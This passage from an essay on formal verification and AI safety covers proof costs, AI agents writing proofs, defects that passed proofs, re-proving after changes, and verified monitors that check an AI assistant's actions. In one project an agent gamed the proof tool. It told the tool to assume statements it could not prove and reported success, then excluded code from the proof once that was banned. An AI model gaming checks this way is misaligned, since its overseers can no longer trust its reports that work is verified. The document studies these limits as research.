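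Some supporters have since moved towards narrower goals. In late 2025, the newsletter *Progress in GSAI*, named after the proposal, became *Can we secure AI with formal methods*. Its stated reasons were that the original vision was "very scifi", that there was more to gain from relatively easy work nobody was doing by default, and that the word "guarantee" did not suggest a series of imperfect defences that cover one another's gaps. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* also recommends proofs as one layer of defence. A proof shows that code meets its specification, but attackers can still exploit side channels such as timing, or differences between the specification and the world.

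### What AI-written proofs cost

seL4 cost about $362 per line of code, including the design, the programming and the correctness proof. The proof of CompCert, a verified compiler for the C language, is more than five times as long as the compiler itself, according to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026). The same paper reports evidence that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves.

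This makes large programs extremely expensive to verify. Linux has about 40 million lines, 4,000 times as many as seL4. The seL4 team thinks that building and verifying a similar kernel again would take 8 person-years. If effort grows with the square of the program's length, as *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* suggests, the same work for Linux would take

8 × 4,000² = 128 million person-years.

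The estimate rests on very little data, but if it holds, verifying ten components of equal size separately would take a tenth of the effort of verifying one program of their combined length. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) gives this as a reason to build an operating system from small modules with narrow connections between them. A monitor that checks an agent's actions is such a module.

AI can now do much of the proving. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 one lemma at a time and up to 30 attempts at each. A proof checker judged the results. The agent proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a framework for verifying programs that do several things at once, and all 217 in a set about Rust's standard library. Earlier AI systems had proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems in easier collections.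 But experts had already worked out which lemmas to prove and in what order, and the model may have seen their published proofs in training.

Models can also write the code and the proof together. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) found that GPT-5.4 did both for 95% of 423 specifications, using up to 50 model calls per specification. These were benchmark problems with the specifications already written.

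*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a more realistic project, in which AI agents wrote and verified security software, including encryption and secure messaging. The person in charge gave general directions but wrote no code or proofs. One encryption scheme, FrodoKEM, took about six hours of supervision. Philipp estimates that a junior developer would have needed six weeks, or 240 working hours, 40 times as long. Including the time spent on review and on preparing the agent's instructions lowers the ratio to about 20. The estimate comes from a single comparison, and Philipp calls it illustrative.

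If effort does grow with the square of a program's length, a 40-fold reduction in effort lets the same team verify a program only about six times as long. The reduction therefore helps more with small monitors, which many more companies could then verify, than with whole operating systems.

Proofs for larger programs are still expensive. In *A Star is Reborn* (2026), AI agents translated the interpreter for the programming language PHP into Rust and proved that the main paths of about 60 of its 80 types of instruction were correct. For about 40 library functions, they proved only that an invariant was preserved. The project stopped there because of the cost of running the models, and finishing would probably cost another $200,000. If about half of the 60,000 lines remained, that is roughly $7 a line. seL4's $362 a line is only loosely comparable, since it also covers designing the kernel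 and building the proof tools.

### Defects that passed every proof

Philipp's agents met all 49,280 proof obligations, the individual statements that the proof tool required. But only a few parts of the software, such as the AES cipher, have a proof of functional correctness. For every communication protocol and every scheme meant to resist quantum computers, the agents proved only that certain run-time errors, such as reading beyond the end of an array, cannot occur. These proofs are useful, but they do little to show that the program does its job.

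FrodoKEM shows the difference. It comes in several sizes, and the agent wrote an encoding step that was right for the smallest size but wrong for the larger ones. Every proof still passed because the program never crashed or read the wrong memory. Published test values for the larger sizes exposed the mistake.

In another case, the agent swapped two fields in the formula for deriving a key in SSH, a protocol for secure remote access. The standard requires

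HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session_id),

where ‖ means joining the fields end to end, but the agent's code put X before H. Every proof passed again, and two computers could even begin a connection. The fault appeared when the program exchanged its first encrypted message with OpenSSH, a widely used independent implementation. Nobody had specified the correct order, so there was nothing for the proof tool to check.

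The agent also cheated by telling the tool to assume some statements about the encryption scheme ML-KEM that it could not prove, then reporting success. After Philipp banned this, the agent began excluding code from the proof instead. A blanket ban on exclusions would have been wrong because some code, such as the part that opens network connections, has to stay outside the proof, so a person had to police them too.

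More careful review of specifications would help, but AI is less reliable at this than at proving. In *ProofPatch* (2026), a language model judged whether formal mathematical statements matched their informal versions and was right 84.5% of the time. It flagged 78 of 143 graduate-level statements as unfaithful, but only 40 of them were. Statements about software may be easier or harder to judge, but either way, a prover cannot correct these mistakes.

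Users may also misunderstand how much of a product the proofs cover. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) describes five vulnerabilities the firm had publicly reported in CE Labs' cryptographic libraries. CE Labs replied that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. The disagreement seems to be partly about which code counts as verified, but users' data can still leak through the unverified parts of a library.

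### What has to be proved again after a change?

A correctness proof depends on both the specification and the details of the code, so almost any change affects part of the proof. The seL4 team reruns all its proofs after each change, and the proof-checking software identifies which parts no longer work. Klein and colleagues report how much work some changes took.

| Change to seL4 | Work to verify it again |
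|---|---|
| A small local optimisation that took a day to write | 2 to 3 days |
| A new request that combines existing ones, also a day's work | About a week at most |
| Single-use capabilities for replying to messages, under 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces, a large addition to the early kernel | 1.5 to 2 person-years |

The size of a code change poorly predicts the effort needed to update the proof. The single-use capabilities needed little new code, but they made the kernel create and delete capabilities in places where it had not done so before. This broke invariants that the rest of the proof relied on, and the repairs took 17% as much effort as the original proof.

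Security proofs about the abstract specification are more stable. If an optimisation leaves the kernel's specified behaviour unchanged, the team has to repair the proof that the code matches the specification, but the integrity and confidentiality proofs still hold. A change to the specification can affect all of these proofs. Adding a new kind of guarantee is also difficult. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) describes work on timing leaks, which requires the specification to record every memory address the kernel touches. Operations that previously only read the kernel's state would then also change that record. The existing proofs were already well over a million lines long, so the researchers developed their model separately to disturb them as little as possible.

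The difference between the two kinds of proof would be larger for the office assistant. The last column of the table assumes, for comparison, that someone has managed to specify good mail handling.

| Change | Invariant that a monitor enforces | Full correctness of the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| New or retrained model | Nothing to prove again | Everything that depends on the model's answers |
| New prompt or memory contents | Nothing, if stored data keep their labels | Every task that the new text could affect |
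| New tool | A case for each new type of action, and a check of the tool's description | Every task that could use the tool |
| New policy | A check that the policy stays within the outer boundary | Every task whose correct result has changed |
| New monitor code | The link between the changed code and its specification | The same link, and any task that depends on the monitor's behaviour |

Adding a new tool can take more work than the table suggests. If the existing invariant is too weak to cover the tool, someone has to strengthen the invariant and prove it again for every existing type of action, as happened with seL4's single-use capabilities. This is manageable for a monitor with a dozen types of action.

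AI should also make proofs easier to repeat. Lean (2026), the organisation behind the proof checker, reports that proofs for Microsoft's cryptographic library SymCrypt adapt as programmers rewrite the code for new hardware. It quotes a SymCrypt team member: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." These claims come from people with a stake in the method, and Lean gives no figures for the effort involved.

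Most software has no written security invariants to prove again. In *CODE-AUGUR* (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent looks for vulnerabilities. Whenever it judges some code to be secure, it writes the assumption behind that judgement into the program. Another tool then tries to break the assumption by generating many inputs. For example, an agent might assume that two counts of colour channels in an image library always agree, but an attacker can supply a file that sets one to 13 and the other to 1. The program later reads past the end of a four-byte area of memory as a result. The method found 22 new vulnerabilities in widely used projects, and developers have fixed or confirmed 16 of them. The assumptions stay in the code, where tools can test them again after the next change. This is testing and not proof, so an assumption that survives may still be false.

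When an agent repairs a broken proof, someone has to check that it has not weakened the statement being proved. A person can reread a security invariant such as "payroll data never reaches an outside address", and the definitions it relies on, after every update. A specification for full correctness can be much longer. The abstract specification of the seL4 kernel, which has far simpler duties than an office assistant, was 4,970 lines long in 2013.
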